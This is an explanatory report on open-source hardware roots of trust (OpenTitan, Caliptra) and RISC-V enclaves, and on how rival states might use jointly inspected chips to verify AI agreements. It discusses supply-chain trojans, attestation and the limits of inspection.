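# Open-source roots of trust and jointly inspected hardware for verification between adversaries

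## What a root of trust is and why a rival would doubt it

A hardware root of trust is the small piece of hardware and fixed code that a device's other security claims depend on. Chromebooks and cloud servers use one to verify that the machine started with the software its maker intended. Researchers who study international agreements on artificial intelligence want to use the same component for the harder job of letting one state check what another state's AI computers are doing. That works only if both states trust the component, and a state has little reason to trust a chip that its rival designed, made or kept in the rival's own building. Several proposals therefore aim for hardware that neither side suspects the other of tampering with.

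*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of a rule that states might want to check. The rule requires a frontier AI model to pass tests of how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction before anyone deploys it widely. Suppose states A and B agree to this rule and B has trained such a model. B will not hand over the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who has them can run the model. A will not hand over its test questions, because B could train the model to pass them. B is the prover, the party whose conduct is in question, and A is the verifier, the party that checks. They agree to load the weights and questions, both encrypted, into a single processor that runs the test and releases only the score.

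A company in A designed that processor, a factory in a third country made it, and it sits in B's data centre. B has to wonder whether the design hides a way to send the weights to A, and A has to wonder whether B, or somebody B has bribed at the factory, changed the chip so that every model passes. This arrangement resembles the real market. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, with Nvidia dominant in design and TSMC of Taiwan in fabrication.

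Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a small version of the exchange for a model developer and an auditor who distrust each other. Their prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It worked, but the protected processor produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to cut the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. They also report that both parties have to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon, and better engineering will not remove that limitation.

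### One boot, from fixed code to signed report

A computer's report that its software is genuine is useless as evidence, because altered software can return the same report as the original. Engineers therefore start with code that nobody can change after manufacture and have each stage of the start-up check the next. *RFC 9334*, an architecture for such checks from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), gives the example of a device with three stages: code in read-only memory (ROM), a bootloader, and an operating system kernel.

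When the power comes on, the processor runs the ROM code. The ROM code reads the bootloader and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the bootloader changes. It stores the fingerprint where the bootloader cannot rewrite it before starting the bootloader, which then does the same for the kernel. If the device only records the fingerprints, somebody else has to judge whether the software is acceptable. A device with secure boot also will not start any stage that lacks a valid signature from an approved party.

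Many devices fold the fingerprints into one running value. Write H for the hash function, cᵢ for the code of stage i, and ‖ for joining two strings. The register starts at r₀ = 0 and each stage updates it:

rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Later software can add to this chain but cannot practically reverse it, so changing the bootloader changes the final value.

To check that value remotely, a verifier sends the device a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The device returns the final value and the nonce under a signature made with a private key that should never leave the chip. This is called an attestation, a signed statement about which hardware and software a device is running. The verifier checks that the signature matches the device's public key, that the manufacturer has certified that key, that the final value matches a reference value for approved software, and that the nonce is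 the one it sent, which rules out a replayed old report.

An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks the operator's software from accessing it. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave boots from a published image, generates a new key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. Each party checks the attestation and encrypts its material with that key, so only the enclave it has checked can decrypt the material. After the test, the enclave signs another attestation linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the result goes into a public log.

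The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly and honestly for a claim like this to hold. For A and B, it includes the processor's logic, the ROM code, the firmware, the circuit that stores the key, the enclave's software and the manufacturer's certificates. Fingerprints cover the software on this list that loads later, but not the circuits or the code that takes the first fingerprint. The IETF document uses the term "roots of trust" for the components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. In commerce the manufacturer vouches for them, but here the manufacturer is subject to the laws of one of the two rivals.

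Hardware is harder to verify than software, as Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer known for open hardware, explains in *Supply Chain Security Talk* on bunnie studios. Anyone can hash a program moments before running it. The equivalent for a chip would be to take it apart and look at every transistor and wire, which is impractical and would probably ruin the chip. Trust in the hardware therefore depends largely on how it was made and who handled it.

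### How a chip comes into being, and who could alter it

Engineers first describe a digital chip in source code at register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between the chip's registers and what logic operates on it. Whoever writes the RTL can plant a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the chip's circuit. For example, a few lines might copy a secret key to an output pin after a rare sequence of inputs. The design house's reviewers could notice, and so could outsiders if the company published the code. *ZTEE*, a supply-chain analysis from the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, explains that full publication is rare because even a willing company often licenses blocks such as memory controllers from suppliers who forbid it.

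Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and their connections, and the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer, usually a GDSII file. The layout consists largely of standard cells, which are ready-made drawings of single gates supplied by the foundry (the factory that makes chips from a layout). An insider at the design house could add gates that never appeared in the RTL. The maker of the design software could in principle do the same, as could the foundry through its cells. To catch this, an inspector needs the RTL, the netlist, the layout and the cell library, and must do a lot of work. Baker and colleagues warn that rerunning the translation may not give the same output twice and that one modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Foundries also require customers to keep the cells secret, which usually prevents a designer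 from publishing the layout even if it owns everything else in it.

The masks, the stencils that print each layer onto silicon, are made from the layout. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) lists the people who could intervene around this point: a dishonest foundry, a single rogue process engineer, or someone who intercepts the files on their way. Huang, quoted in DSHR's Blog's *Bunnie Huang's Betrusted Project* (2020), has edited masks as part of his ordinary work and calls chips "surprisingly malleable" even after the design is nominally final. Functional testing, in which the manufacturer feeds a chip inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, is poor at finding such changes, because a trojan that waits for a rare input behaves normally until then. Delayering is more reliable. It involves removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each and comparing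 the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, and the inspector must have the layout.

Other firms then package and test the chip. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may have access to a chip between the foundry and the buyer, and any of them could swap it for one that looks the same from outside. The chip also receives its secret keys and certificates along the way, a step called provisioning. If the factory generates the key on its own equipment and writes it into the chip, the factory can keep a copy. This is the only attack in the chain that no later inspection of the chip can find, because copying a key leaves no physical trace on it.

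A chip that makes its own key from electrical noise does better, because the private half never has to leave the silicon. The public half still has to reach the manufacturer's register unaltered, as the IETF document points out, or an attacker can get its own key certified in place of the chip's. The party that runs the register could also issue a certificate for a key that belongs to no chip.

Finally, somebody mounts the chip on a board, installs the board and maintains it for years. *SenTrojan* (2026), which concerns sensors, describes assemblers and maintenance staff who replace components, add small circuits or reroute the tracks on a board, and a server offers the same opportunities. For A and B, these people are B's employees. Seals, cameras and visiting inspectors might detect such changes, but the time between inspections makes this harder. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*,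 on bunnie studios, Huang describes the gap between when somebody checks a thing and when somebody uses it. For software this gap can shrink to almost nothing, but for a server in a rival's data centre it is as long as the interval between inspections.

### Five questions behind a valid signature

A signature that passes every check shows that someone with access to a certified key signed the fresh message. To conclude that an honest chip ran the approved software, A needs answers to five more questions, and the signature can pass even if any of those answers is bad.

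| Question | How the answer can be bad while the signature still verifies |
|---|---|
| Is the published design honest? | The RTL itself contains a trojan or a deliberate weakness. The chip works as designed and the approved software yields the approved fingerprint. |
| Does the layout implement it? | The design house publishes clean RTL and sends the foundry a layout with extra gates. Fingerprints of software do not change. |
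| Do the chips match the layout? | The foundry alters the masks. The added circuit sits beside a key that signs as before. |
| Is the device in use one of those chips, and unaltered? | Inspectors approve good chips and the operator installs others, or attaches a probe to a genuine one. |
| Does anyone else hold its keys? | A person with a copy of the key signs whatever report is convenient on an ordinary computer, with no enclave involved. |

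A rival needs a good answer to every one of these questions, because a bad answer to any of them is enough to justify doubt. Baker and colleagues describe a case that an engineer's normal tests of these questions might miss. A chip could contain a genuine open-source root of trust that is only a decoy, with no working connection to the rest of the chip. An inspector who confirmed that the block was present and correct would have learned nothing about the part that runs the AI model. They also note that firmware at the start of the chain attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own alterations. They suggest scanning the memory that holds the first-stage code, which again requires physical inspection.

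### Why commercial security does not settle the matter

Security engineers generally have to distrust only one party at a time. For example, a cloud customer distrusts the cloud operator but trusts the chip's manufacturer, and a chip designer distrusts the foundry but trusts itself. According to Baker and colleagues, in verification between states a government may coordinate designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users so that they all collude against the verifier. Several of the security experts they interviewed said that this differed from the threats they usually work on.

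A verifier who cannot assume that even one link in the supply chain is honest has to do checks that others can skip. These include independently comparing the chip's layout with its RTL, because the designer can't be relied on to have done so, and measuring power with an outside meter, because the chip's own activity counters can't be trusted. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency, shows that the commercial world has begun to think about adversaries who cooperate across several stages of production, at a time when most design companies rely on offshore foundries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that hardware backdoors need not worry most users but matter a great deal when the suspects are states, and that confidence would have to extend to Nvidia, TSMC, Micron, Intel and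 others in the chain.

Honest mistakes add to the difficulty, because a verifier who finds a flaw can seldom tell whether somebody planted it. Flaws are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies.

Researchers disagree about how strict the resulting standard should be. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes attaching a guarding processor to each AI chip, holds that such devices would have to be fully open source, auditable and secure against tampering by states before all parties could trust them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the AI chips are insecure, and Baker and colleagues do not rule out that existing on-chip features are already good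 enough. They add that governments have options that cloud customers lack, most importantly on-site inspection. These possibilities are unproven, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested.

### False reports and leaked secrets

The verifier (A in the example) fears that the chip will report a passing score that the model did not earn. The prover (B) fears that its weights will leak or that the device contains a hidden means of sabotage. A can still act on a false report that it uncovers a year later, but B cannot undo a leak of its weights.

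Each side also has defences that do little for the other. B controls the building, so it can keep the machine off the internet and cap the amount of data that leaves, which gives even a chip with a backdoor few ways to leak anything. These limits don't help A, which needs the computation to be correct. A might supply a chip from factories it trusts and seal it in an enclosure that shows signs of opening. That chip would be unilaterally trusted, meaning that only the side that supplied it trusts it, and B would have to rely entirely on its control of the building and the network connections to contain it. A mutually trusted chip is one that both rivals accept as free of the other's backdoors.

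Some fixes protect one party but increase the risk to the other. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors, so that each party can later rely on the attestation it trusts. This better protects A against a false score, but it makes B's weights more likely to leak, because they now sit in several enclaves and an attacker needs to break only one.

### Remedies, maturity and evidence

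Engineers and policy researchers have proposed five remedies. The designers of an open-source root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, publish the RTL so that both sides can search it for trojans. RISC-V enclaves extend that openness to the processor around the root of trust, using an instruction set that anyone may implement without a licence. In joint inspection, the two sides examine randomly chosen chips from a batch and compare them with the agreed layout. Redundancy across vendors means running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, so that a trojan in one device shows up as a difference in the results. Split keys use a threshold scheme, in which a set number of key holders must act together to use a key, so that one dishonest holder cannot forge a report alone.

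The remedies address different questions. Publishing RTL helps show that the design is honest but does not address the foundry, and inspecting a sample of chips cannot show whether keys were copied. The remedies also differ in maturity, which has four levels: described on paper, shown in a laboratory, shipped in products, and used between rival states. Reaching the last level takes more than improving the product. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains that Google wanted an open design because it could not fully assess the closed parts it had been buying. But Google was choosing hardware for its own machines and could pick its own manufacturer, a freedom that neither A nor B can give the other.

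A shipped product is evidence that firms can make a design in quantity at a price somebody will pay. A mathematical proof covers every input, including the rare ones that tests miss, but it is about a model of the design and applies to the chip only if the chip matches that model. Laboratory experiments on inspection measure how many known alterations a method caught in particular chips, but an attacker who has read the results may hide the next alteration better. Given such a detection rate, inspectors can use probability theory to calculate how many chips they need to sample, provided the operator has had no influence on which chips they draw. Only historical cases record what distrustful governments accepted, and those cases involved other equipment. Design studies describe how the pieces could fit together and identify which ones nobody has built yet.

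## Open roots of trust in shipped products: OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, have published RTL for roots of trust that are now in products on sale. OpenTitan's main design is a separate chip that sits on a circuit board beside the processor it protects. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip designers build into a CPU, a GPU or a storage controller. An inspector from A or B could therefore examine an OpenTitan chip on its own in a laboratory, but a Caliptra block in a GPU shares the chip with tens of billions of transistors whose design the manufacturer keeps secret.

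### How Earl Grey starts up and derives its identity

Google began OpenTitan in 2018 with several partners, including lowRISC, the non-profit company in Cambridge that hosts the project. OpenTitan's first design, Earl Grey, is a complete small computer on one chip. Its processor core, Ibex, uses the RISC-V instruction set. Researchers have also used Ibex as a test subject in studies of hardware trojans. The chip has a key manager and accelerators for encryption, hashing and the large-number arithmetic of digital signatures. It also has ROM, flash, working memory and one-time programmable memory (OTP), in which each bit can change only once. *Pentimento* (2023), a study of the traces that data leave in programmable chips, used the design as a realistic target and identified twenty security-critical assets in it, including keys in the OTP and the key manager.

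*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes the start-up sequence. The ROM code runs first and checks the signature on the next stage, ROM_EXT, against public keys in the OTP that belong to the "Silicon Creator", the company responsible for the chip. ROM_EXT then checks the chip owner's firmware, restricts its access to sensitive parts of the chip, and hands over control. The owner's firmware can later ask ROM_EXT to start a different copy of the firmware next time, to transfer the chip to a new owner, or to raise the minimum version the chip accepts, so nobody can reinstall an old version with a known flaw.

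These signature checks decide what may run. To prove remotely what did run, the chip needs a signing key, and an industry scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) makes that key depend on the firmware. Each chip holds its own secret number, the Unique Device Secret. Write s₀ for this secret and KDF for a key-derivation function, which turns one secret into another and which nobody can practically reverse. With H and cᵢ again standing for the hash function and the code of stage i, the secret for each stage is:

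sᵢ = KDF(sᵢ₋₁, H(cᵢ))

The chip computes the secret sᵢ before it starts stage i and hides the earlier secret from the code that follows. Keys for signing attestations come from these secrets. Changing one bit of a stage changes its secret and all later ones, so altered firmware gets different keys than the approved version.

If B's agents steal the Silicon Creator's private key and sign a malicious ROM_EXT, the chip will run it, but the malicious code receives the wrong secret and cannot pass for the approved version. Stealing the Unique Device Secret does far more damage. The firmware and the derivation are public, so anyone who knows s₀ can calculate every later key.

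A life-cycle controller records whether the chip is in factory testing, in normal use or back with its maker for fault analysis, and enables or disables debugging access accordingly. Some changes of state require secret unlock tokens, which the chip stores encrypted in the OTP. A flaw in this logic could give someone debugging access to a chip that holds live secrets.

OpenTitan's programmers also assume that an attacker may have physical access to the chip and disturb it with a laser or voltage spike during a check. The code therefore repeats important comparisons and stores true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These values differ in eight bits, so one flipped bit cannot change false to true.

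### From announcement to Chromebooks

OpenTitan was publicly announced in November 2019. Its Earl Grey design reached tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the foundry, in November 2023. The Taiwanese chipmaker Nuvoton started production in February 2025. The first products, Chromebooks, followed in March 2026, more than six years after the announcement.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that engineers run more than 40,000 tests every night. The tests exercise more than 90% of the design's source code (code coverage) and more than 90% of a list of intended behaviours (functional coverage). Such high coverage is good for finding mistakes but not for finding trojans, because a trojan's behaviour would not be on the list.

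Earl Grey can also check firmware signatures made with SLH-DSA, a hash-based scheme that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. This is useful because an agreement between states might have to last for decades. However, it protects secure boot and not attestation, and Google promises post-quantum attestation only for the second generation. An adversary who later had a large quantum computer might therefore be able to forge a first-generation chip's attestation reports, even if it couldn't get the chip to accept its own firmware.

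Google's data centres would be a closer precedent for A and B than a laptop, but no announcement confirms that OpenTitan is in use there. In February 2025 Google planned to ship it in Chromebooks that year and expected data-centre use to follow shortly afterwards. In March 2026 Google wrote that bring-up, the work of getting new hardware to function in its machines for the first time, was under way for the data centres and should finish later that year. Later sources are inconsistent. TechRadar's *Chromebooks and datacentres today, Pixel and more tomorrow* presents data-centre use as current in its headline but as planned in its text. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German security research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, states in one place that the chip will "soon" be in Google's data centres and in another that it is already in servers. lowRISC's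 *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026), from August, gives Chromebooks as Earl Grey's commercial use. MacDonald and colleagues, writing in late 2026, also name only Chromebooks. Until someone reports a finished deployment, it is safer to treat data-centre use as planned. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes an in-house chip, Titan, as the root of trust in those data centres.

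OpenTitan also has a version called Darjeeling, which chip designers build into larger server chips. The chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. lowRISC describes Darjeeling as commercially adopted for server chips but does not name a server that contains it.

The partners are now developing a second Earl Grey. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, the new chip will use a different manufacturing process, and development in the open will continue into the first half of 2027. A new process requires a new layout, so if A and B had already inspected the first generation's silicon, they would have to repeat that inspection for the second.

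### Attacks on the finished chip

Fraunhofer AISEC worked with Google and lowRISC to test engineering samples and production chips. The testers exposed the silicon by chemical etching and precise milling, and used the light that transistors emit when switching to help locate the parts worth attacking. They tried to recover keys from side channels, which are physical traces such as the power a chip draws while it uses a key. They also injected faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses to make the chip skip or corrupt a security check. The tests covered the Ibex core, the memory, the encryption blocks and the accelerator for signature arithmetic, and the testers assumed an attacker with physical access and very strong equipment.

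This threat matches A's worry about B unusually well, because B has the machine in its own building and could spend months trying to extract the attestation key. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the tests led to several hardening measures and better tools. Neither of the institute's accounts reports how many attacks succeeded, how much effort they took or which weaknesses remain in the production chip, so A cannot work out from them how long the chip would resist a state laboratory. The laboratory site's certificate at EAL 7, the highest Common Criteria level, is not a rating of OpenTitan.

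Fraunhofer was also not fully independent of the project. lowRISC supplied expertise and special test firmware, and in June 2026 the institute joined the OpenTitan coalition as its official testing partner. The test software, which the project publishes, may be more useful to two rivals than Fraunhofer's findings. Laboratories in A and B could each buy chips, repeat the attacks and compare results without having to trust Fraunhofer. These tests would still not establish the chip's origins. Even a chip that resists every laser attack can contain a trojan, and Fraunhofer does not describe comparing the silicon with its layout.

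### Searches for flaws in the published RTL

Because OpenTitan's bug reports are public, outsiders can count its bugs, and they have counted many. Ah-kiow and Tan (2024), in *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, collected 235 closed reports of RTL bugs that OpenTitan's developers had filed by May 2023. They removed 65 that had no traceable fix or were not clearly design errors. They read the remaining 170 by hand and judged that 90 could harm confidentiality, integrity or availability under OpenTitan's threat model. The cryptographic blocks had the most of these security bugs. Security bugs made up roughly half of the total each year, and developers closed them in 21 days on average, compared with 36 for other bugs.

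A third of the fixes changed at most ten lines, and more than half touched a single file, which shows how little code can separate a secure design from an insecure one. For *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023), researchers made small edits to the RTL that weakened safeguards in OpenTitan's ROM controller, life-cycle logic and key manager, then tested whether language models could repair them. A saboteur could make similar edits and pass them off as mistakes.

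Some flaws arise only when several modules interact. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018), which predates OpenTitan's public release, tested industry tools and manual review on such flaws and found that both missed particular classes of bug. Language models have since made searching for flaws take much less effort. MacDonald and colleagues built a system in which AI agents read each source file alongside the project's threat model and report possible flaws. A reviewer agent rejects weak reports, and another agent tries to trigger the remaining flaws in simulation. The project's maintainers then judge the results.

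One scan of Earl Grey's top-level RTL, 23,500 lines in 100 files, cost $146 and yielded five reports. The agents reproduced all five bugs in simulation, and the maintainers confirmed them as previously unknown and security-relevant. A scan of ROM_EXT yielded three more reports, which the maintainers also confirmed. Years of nightly tests had not caught any of the eight bugs. Bugs here include missing countermeasures that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as a physical attack, so some of the eight may not be exploitable on their own.

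More flaws probably remain. When MacDonald and colleagues scanned one part of Caliptra's firmware five times with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan. Their best run found 17 of 34 known Caliptra bugs. Four of the five authors did this work while at Google, a founder of both projects, but the method does not require a friendly insider. B could run a similar search on its own computers with its own model and keep the results secret.

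At least two Caliptra maintainers independently labelled 56 of the reports as real security bugs or false alarms. They agreed 51% of the time, which was no better than chance by the study's statistical measure. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, and another to whether a required safeguard was missing. These reviewers shared a project, its documentation and an interest in its success. Reviewers from A and B would share much less, and what one side considered a missing precaution might look like a back door to the other.

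Researchers can avoid some of this argument by checking a property that both sides have stated exactly. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) does this for a constant key inside OpenTitan's OTP controller. The controller uses this key to encrypt other secrets, including the device's root secret and the unlock tokens, and no information about the key should leave the controller. The researchers add tracking logic to a simulation so that anything computed from the key carries a label, then measure how many labelled bits reach a given signal per unit of time. The method can catch an indirect leak that a person reading the code would overlook, but it covers only the input sequences in the simulation.

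### Caliptra, a block inside another company's chip

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, introduced Caliptra in 2022 with AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Until then, chipmakers had built their own roots of trust, with inconsistent security properties, and server designers compensated by adding an extra chip to the motherboard. Caliptra gives chipmakers a common block to put inside the processor.

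Anyone may read, use and contribute to the design. But according to *Caliptra*, a presentation by CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware organisation that hosts the code, a technical committee made up of the four founding companies controls the trademark and decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. All four companies are American, and any three of them can settle such an issue.

When the host chip powers up, Caliptra starts from its own ROM. MacDonald and colleagues explain that the ROM code checks a signed list of fingerprints and compares the two later stages of Caliptra's firmware with it. Caliptra derives its keys from a per-chip Unique Device Secret using the DICE method, which Earl Grey also uses. The host chip's own start-up hardware measures other firmware and sends the measurements to Caliptra, which stores them and can issue signed reports of them. Once running, Caliptra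 accepts more than 100 kinds of command from the rest of the chip, including some for deriving identities for other components.

Version 1.0 supplied this identity, measurement and attestation, and let the machine's owner, as well as the vendor, authorise the firmware. Version 2.0 added post-quantum signatures, controllers for the life cycle and for the fuses that store secrets, and a second small processor for firmware specific to the host chip. Caliptra loads that processor's firmware itself, so the open block has a larger role in starting the machine. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025. This version added post-quantum key exchange and protected the post-quantum hardware against side-channel attacks. It also added key management for encrypted storage drives, a feature Microsoft and Google developed with Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm.

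*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), an article for Microsoft, puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in cryptographic hardware and key handling. A determined team could review a design of this size, which is far smaller than the GPU around it. Outside firms carry out formal property verification, which mathematically proves stated properties of a model of the design, and independent reviewers assess the security. The project also publishes its test benches and coverage reports.

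Caliptra's core firmware still shipped with flaws. MacDonald and colleagues examined every change made to it between its March 2026 release and late October and identified fixes for 34 security-relevant bugs in that release. Five of the bugs have public vulnerability numbers. In one bug they describe, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking the sender's privileges or the memory address supplied, so an unprivileged part of the host chip could disable the service or transfer data to and from arbitrary memory. Maintainers can correct such errors in later firmware, but errors in the ROM code or RTL persist in every chip already made.

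It is easier to find out which companies support Caliptra than which products contain it. PUFsecurity (2026), a vendor of security circuits, states that its technology is in Caliptra products from ASPEED, a leading maker of chips that manage servers remotely, and in chips from unnamed memory and networking companies. Axiado reports that it has integrated Caliptra into its server control chip and demonstrated it on machines with AMD processors, but this does not mean that the AMD processors contain Caliptra. Microsoft claims "broad adoption" in its article, and AMD and Nvidia endorsed the project at its launch, but none of the three named a product. MacDonald and colleagues confirm that Caliptra ships in data-centre chips, but none of these documents identifies an AI accelerator that contains it, and AI accelerators are the chips that A and B most need to check.

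### What publication leaves out

According to Google, the OpenTitan partners publish RTL, verification code, integration guidelines and reference firmware, but a finished chip needs several other things. The table compares OpenTitan and Caliptra on the parts that a buyer normally cannot examine.

| Part | Earl Grey | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and standard cells | With the manufacturer, under the foundry's secrecy rules | With the designer of the host chip, under the same kind of rules |
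| Analog circuits | The physical noise source, clocks and sensors, which digital RTL cannot describe fully | The noise source, which the host chip's designer supplies |
| Memory blocks | Physical designs of the flash, OTP and other memories | ROM, working memory and fuses in a "wrapper" around the published block |
| Provisioning | What actually happened to each chip's secrets in the factory | The same, with the host chip's maker in charge |
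| Firmware signing keys | Silicon Creator for ROM_EXT, owner for later firmware | Vendor, with additional authorisation by the owner |
| Surroundings | The processor that the chip protects | The whole CPU, GPU or other host chip |

Some of the most sensitive parts are closed. PUFsecurity's product generates the Unique Device Secret from small manufacturing differences between chips, and also provides one-time memory and the random-number source. A reviewer could read every line of Caliptra and confirm that it derives keys from s₀ correctly, while a closed circuit supplied an s₀ that its designer could predict. A weak noise source could similarly make supposedly random keys guessable. In either case, an attacker could work out keys without anyone having copied them at the factory.

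OpenTitan's constant key is built into the circuit, so a manufacturer who wants to keep it secret has to make a chip that differs from the public files in at least that value. Inspectors who compared the whole chip with its layout would still learn the key. A and B would therefore have to decide in advance which constants may differ and who may see them.

Signing keys are easier to overlook because inspectors can't see them in silicon. Google points out that ownership transfer lets a new owner update on its own schedule without another company's signature. But the Silicon Creator's keys still govern ROM_EXT, which runs before the owner's code, so that company can approve a replacement for it. Rivals could place those keys under joint control, but neither project's ordinary commercial arrangements require it.

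Some documents are also restricted. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan Introduces New Membership Tiers and Deliverables to Accelerate Deployment* (2026), only paying members get full verification reports, and only the two higher tiers get certification documents. The checklists for sending a design to the foundry and early notice of vulnerabilities are limited to the top tier. Early notice gives companies time to prepare patches before criminals learn of a flaw, but between states it would let one side learn of a weakness in the shared chip before the other. MacDonald and colleagues likewise withhold the details of their new findings until the projects have fixed the flaws. If A's companies received such a report first, B would want it at the same time.

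### An honest block in a dishonest chip

Baker and colleagues' warning about a decoy root of trust applies more directly to Caliptra than to a separate chip. A's inspectors could compare all 1.64 million of Caliptra's gates with the public RTL and find no difference, yet a hidden part of the GPU could still start the real computation from other firmware.

A dishonest manufacturer would not have to disconnect the block. Caliptra receives some of its measurements from the host chip's own start-up hardware, which is usually closed. If that hardware measures the approved firmware and then runs a different copy, Caliptra signs a false report. Adding a commercial product can introduce more closed hardware. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a root of trust from Rambus that leaves the Caliptra core unmodified and handles its traffic with the processor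 and the rest of the chip. This may well improve security against ordinary attackers, but for A and B it puts another proprietary component between the signed report and what it describes.

An inspector could rule out the crudest decoy by changing one bit of the approved firmware and checking whether the chip refuses to start or reports a different fingerprint. If it does neither, the block has no effective role. If it does either, the inspector knows that one working path exists between the firmware and the report. The manufacturer could still have designed a second path that opens after a secret signal and stays closed during inspections.

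To rule that out, reviewers would need evidence about the circuitry around Caliptra. They would have to trace the reset signals and show that the computing cores cannot start before the check is complete. They would also have to show that the cores fetch their instructions from the same memory that Caliptra measured, and that nothing can alter this memory between the check and its use. They would have to examine debugging ports and other processors on the chip too, because any of them might write to that memory. Version 2.0 makes the intended path easier to review because the open block itself loads the second processor's firmware, but the designer of the surrounding chip could still add another path.

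This evidence would consist of the RTL for the host chip's start-up, memory and bus circuits, a comparison of that RTL with the layout, and a comparison of the layout with the silicon. A manufacturer might try to disclose these circuits and keep its valuable arithmetic units secret. To satisfy a rival, it would have to show that the undisclosed units cannot influence the disclosed ones, which is difficult when they share wires and memory.

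A separate chip like Earl Grey makes part of its connection to the processor visible. Firmware for such chips can hold other components in reset until it has checked their software, and an inspector can follow the reset wire across the board and measure the signal. But the processor itself remains closed, so it could respond correctly to the reset and then run code from a hidden store.

### What a rival could accept from an open design

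Openness helps B most in judging whether the published design is honest. B's engineers can read the RTL, simulate it and run their own searches without A's permission or presence. The evidence from OpenTitan and Caliptra supports moderate confidence in that judgment. Such searches find real flaws at low cost, but repeated searches keep finding different ones, so B could never be sure it had found them all.

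Published RTL also gives inspectors one of the files they need to check whether a layout implements the design. It provides no evidence about the factory's work or about the particular chip in B's building. An open design can show that the chip has no intended route for releasing its secret keys, but it can't show whether the factory copied those keys while writing or reading them.

Google's use of OpenTitan is good evidence that a company can manufacture an open root of trust at commercial quality and fit it into an ordinary product. It gives little reason to think a rival state would accept one, because Google helped write the design and controls the products that use it, and Chromebook buyers don't have to examine the chip.

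Large sales would not prove that the chips are free of trojans either, because users would not notice a dormant one. A manufacturer could also sell unaltered chips to the public and altered ones to a particular foreign buyer, and even a perfect inspection of the public chips would miss the attack. The open licence lets B avoid A's suppliers by having the chips made from the RTL in a factory that B trusts, but A would then have the same doubts about B's factory.

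## RISC-V enclaves: proofs, prototypes and available hardware

Even with a perfect root of trust, A and B still rely on a separate, closed processor to run the test and handle the decrypted weights. RISC-V enclaves would also open part of this processor to inspection. Since 2016, researchers in the United States and China have published several designs, some with mathematical proofs. These designs mainly protect work on general-purpose processor cores, but developers run large AI models on accelerators such as GPUs.

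### Open instructions, closed circuits

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor must carry out, such as adding two numbers or reading a memory location. RISC-V, pronounced "risk-five", is an instruction set that RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library* describes as an open standard. By contrast, designers have to buy a licence to use Arm's instruction set.

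The RISC-V standard specifies what each instruction must do but not the circuits that carry it out. A company can therefore sell a RISC-V processor and keep its RTL secret, and that processor could obey every published instruction while containing a trojan that an unpublished one switches on. In *Keystone*, Lee, Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2019) ran their open-source enclave system on four RISC-V processors. Three had public RTL that B could have read, but in this experiment they existed only as emulations on reprogrammable chips. The fourth, the FU540 from the American company SiFive, was a finished chip that B could have bought, but its design was closed.

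### How Keystone isolates and measures an enclave

B controls the operating system on its own server, so the enclave must be protected from it. RISC-V has three levels of privilege. Applications run in user mode, and the operating system runs in supervisor mode. Machine mode has the most privilege and controls access to memory. Keystone runs a small program called the security monitor in machine mode. B's operating system still controls when, and whether, the enclave runs, but it cannot read the enclave's memory.

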